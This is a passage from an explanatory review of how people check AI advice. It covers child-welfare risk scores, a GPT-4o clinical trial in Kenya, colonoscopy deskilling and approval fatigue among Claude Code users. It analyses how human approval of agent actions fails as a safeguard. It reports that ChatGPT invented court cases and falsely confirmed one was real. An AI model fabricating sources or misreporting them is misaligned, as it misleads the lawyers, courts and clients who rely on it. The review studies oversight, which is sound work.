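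| Single adviser replaced by debate | 84% → 70% | 37% → 70% | 30% |

Every design in the table made people reject more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Forcing on the ingredient, evidence on every option, and debate increased rejection of wrong advice much more than rejection of right advice, so they did more than make people suspicious. The results for the other two designs show little beyond added suspicion. The table omits Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus because people who chose to solve a photograph themselves could still end up with the AI's answer. The bonus may have improved results both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, as links to sources did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

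The error rates in the last column are high for a current AI, but they are based on the assumption that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. With an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, either forcing on the ingredient or showing evidence on every option would reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong answer did about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Designers could also use these methods only where the AI is likely to be wrong, as with the targeted bonus. For example, on the half of Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews where the AI was less confident, it was wrong 28 percent of the time, and the better designs in the table would barely do more good than harm. On the other half, it was wrong 4 percent of the time, and people would do better to take its advice.

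## Observations of AI advice in everyday use

Most participants in the experiments had little to lose from a wrong answer and finished within about an hour. People who use AI at work face real consequences, have other cases waiting, and have months to form habits. Researchers can observe how these conditions affect people's judgment, but workloads, patients and software often change at the same time as the AI is introduced, which makes it harder to identify the cause of any effect.

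### Child-welfare calls with faulty risk scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county can't investigate them all. Unnecessary investigations burden families, but a child can die if a necessary one is missed. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has helped call workers choose which calls to investigate. It uses county records to predict how likely each child is to be placed in care or to be the subject of another call. Workers see one score from 1 to 20, which is the highest for any child involved. If the predicted risk of placement in care is high enough, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

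The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores, mainly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Workers investigated almost 60 percent of calls whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of other calls with the same displayed scores. The two rates would have been equal if workers had followed only the displayed score. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Among calls for which the tool required a supervisor's approval to drop, they investigated 66 percent overall and 57 percent of those it had flagged by mistake.

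The workers took the tool into account. Before they had it, they investigated 58 percent of the calls it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent, although the share of all calls they investigated stayed at around 45 percent.

The workers could correct the score because they had information the model didn't use, including the details of the call. They could also open the county's records, which still showed the correct history, such as four earlier investigations of a family, when the tool was counting it as zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

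The tool displayed no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros but might also have led workers to trust the list and stop opening the original records.

This kind of error was unusually easy for people to correct, because they could look up the inputs that were wrong. The study doesn't show whether they would notice a bad prediction based on correct inputs. It also measures workers' decisions mainly against the model's own recalculated score, which used records that may have changed since the call. If investigations led to some of those changes, they also produced part of the agreement between workers and the recalculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros. They also have some independent support from the decisions of the social workers who visited the families. In the 11-to-15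 range, the social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, and after 15 percent of the others.

A child welfare worker may override a risk score without thinking it is wrong. The tool predicts events such as removal from the home, whereas the worker has to decide whether a visit is worthwhile. A child may need help without being at any risk of removal, or a visit may be unnecessary because another team saw the family last week. How often workers follow the score therefore doesn't measure how well they judge it.

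### Officials who follow advice selectively

People who can correct a tool's mistakes can also apply the tool unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in jailing rates between Black and white defendants grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. These findings come from court records, which may omit relevant information that judges sometimes had.

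*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. None of them found that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In one, 904 people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

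Experiments with actual officials found no sign that they follow AI advice selectively depending on a person's group, and the evidence from Kentucky has other possible explanations. Allegheny County's records show no sign of the problem either. After the county launched its tool, workers investigated more of the high-risk calls about both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. To check whether its own staff are selective, an agency has to compare override rates between groups, because an acceptable overall rate can hide a large difference.

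### An AI that reads the clinician's notes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a feature of the clinics' record software. It sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem the model finds. The advice appears without the officer asking for it, and the officer can ignore it.

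WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how AI advice can work at its best. A four-month-old boy came in with what looked like a cold. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, saw a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could test the AI's suggestion in seconds, so she did not have to decide whether to trust it.

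The trial's primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. WEMU reports this as a 23 percent decrease in failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the AI. The adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. A single clinic treated 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the others.

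The trial found no clear effect on patients. The researchers' best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the AI. But the software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care.

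The panel judged 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their response justified in only 284. At most 195 of the 716 unjustified responses could have been cases where an officer followed the advice fully, so at least 521 were failures to follow it fully. Underreliance was the main problem here, as it was for the radiologists reading knee scans.

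Good management might reduce how often clinicians ignore AI warnings. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports on an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics, in which officers with the AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI makes the model and took part in the study. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports that officers at first ignored over 35 percent of critical warnings, and that managers responded by coaching them and tracking ignored alerts. The later trial added no incentives or enforcement. Nobody has randomly assigned the coaching, so its effect is unknown.

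An improvement was also hard to show at Penda because it already had regular audits and feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the reminder system Penda used before the AI, combined with other quality work, had a large effect. Officers in the two groups also shared clinics, so some of the AI's advice may have reached the comparison group. A clinic with weaker routines might gain more from the same software.

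AI support has had better results in mammography screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings per scan, and had 44 percent less reading to do. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show synergy. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with this kind of task because a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but it is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory.

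People who check advice one case at a time can also fail to notice that a system is bad overall. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms, as Sánchez reports. Individual doctors could not easily discover this, since a missed case produces no alert to check.

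### Does routine use erode skill?

A doctor needs her own skill to overrule an AI, so it matters whether working with one weakens that skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

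This share fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated and focused without it.

A heavier workload could instead have caused the decline, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list and may have changed the mix of patients as well as the pace of work. The decline persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting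 the colon.

The examinations with AI are a further reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also below the 28.4 percent from before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Busier days or different patients could explain lower detection both with and without the AI, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a Norwegian trial. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted the examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

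| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio before adjusting for differences between patients was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a decline as large as the corresponding Polish estimate of 0.70.

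The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once the AI is gone, which would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial also did not count very small adenomas, and the Polish doctors may have mainly missed those. The Polish data are consistent with this, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the AI, since they found no more with it than without it.

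If the Polish decline is real, it also means that trials comparing AI-assisted with unaided doctors at the same hospital may overstate the benefit of AI. In the Polish centres, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, but the higher figure was no better than the detection rate before the centres began using AI.

### Approving what a software agent does

Claude Code is Anthropic's program in which an AI agent writes and runs code on the user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93 percent of the requests according to figures cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's later *Auto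 mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 97. The approval rate may have risen from 93 to 97 percent because users read less or because the agent got better.

In one test, according to the software site Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people who performed like these testers would answer about 7,400 requests for each dangerous command they stopped.

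These figures come from the vendor, Anthropic, which used them to justify making the classifier the default on most of its plans. Testers may also be less careful than developers whose own files are at risk. And a classifier that blocked almost everything would catch most dangerous commands, so a fair comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked. Still, the testers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, so permission requests can't be much of a safeguard unless real users are far more attentive.

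Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. This is plausible because a plan is short and users can compare it with what they want. But users also reject sound plans when they change their minds, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

In a study of millions of interactions, Anthropic found that experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. According to the wiki jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The interruption rate rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

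In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, but the data can't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. People who approve each step can refuse instead of interrupting, so some increase in interruptions would follow from the change of settings alone. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, adds that the default required manual approval, so part of the shift may reflect people adjusting the product to their taste. Users who disliked the agent also probably never reached 750 sessions.

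### Why a long record is harder to check than an answer

If an agent takes 200 actions and gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of a run with no mistakes is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each action needs 67 minutes to read the record, and in about four runs out of five she will find no mistakes. Anthropic's longest runs lasted over 45 minutes by early 2026, and the agent can start another run while she is still reading.

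A person approving an AI agent's actions can't judge them one by one. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent made a complete copy 20 steps earlier, but disastrous if the copy failed. The request to delete looks the same in both cases, so she has to remember or reconstruct everything the agent has done to that folder. A doctor may also find it difficult to check an AI's answer about a knee scan, but the scan doesn't change while the doctor is looking at it.

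Some mistakes are omissions, which a reviewer can't find by looking for wrong lines in an agent's record. If the agent should have tested a program on an empty file but didn't, she has to know that the test was needed and check the whole record for it, much as a doctor has to look through every image to confirm that a ligament is intact. If she reads the record only after the run, the agent may already have done damage, whereas she can discard a wrong answer before acting on it.

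Reviewers can avoid some of this work by checking the result instead of the record. Automatic tests can quickly show whether the finished program does what the tests require, however the agent got there. But they cover only what someone thought to test, and a program can pass them all even if the agent deleted the wrong folder along the way. Reviewers can also save careful reading for work where a mistake would do the most harm. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when needed, but he reviews the agent's comments himself when they concern other teams' work.

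### Invented court cases

People sometimes fail to check AI answers even when checking would be quick. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. One of the fined lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the reply that it was. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers supplied fake text that ChatGPT had also generated.

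In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court in London considered documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The client seems to have relied on the solicitor to get the law right, as clients normally do.

Citations are among the easiest AI outputs to check. Legal databases are nearly complete, so a failed search is strong evidence that a case doesn't exist. Checking whether a real case supports the argument still requires reading it. Fok and Weld's theory explains why a checkable answer can help people, but these lawyers didn't benefit because they either didn't check the citations or asked the same system that had made the mistake.

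Such reports show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked the results, or how many invented citations both the opponent and the judge missed. The number of reported cases can also increase because courts have become more suspicious. Medicine has the same difficulty. Sofi reports two deaths in the earlier Kenyan study that officers might have prevented by following the AI's alerts, and Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Reports like these leave out patients who recovered after an officer ignored a red alert and patients whom a doctor saved by ignoring bad advice.

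To estimate a rate, someone would have to look up every citation in a random sample of court filings, including citations nobody had questioned. The Kenyan panel's review of 1,000 red alerts came closer, because it included cases where nothing had visibly gone wrong.
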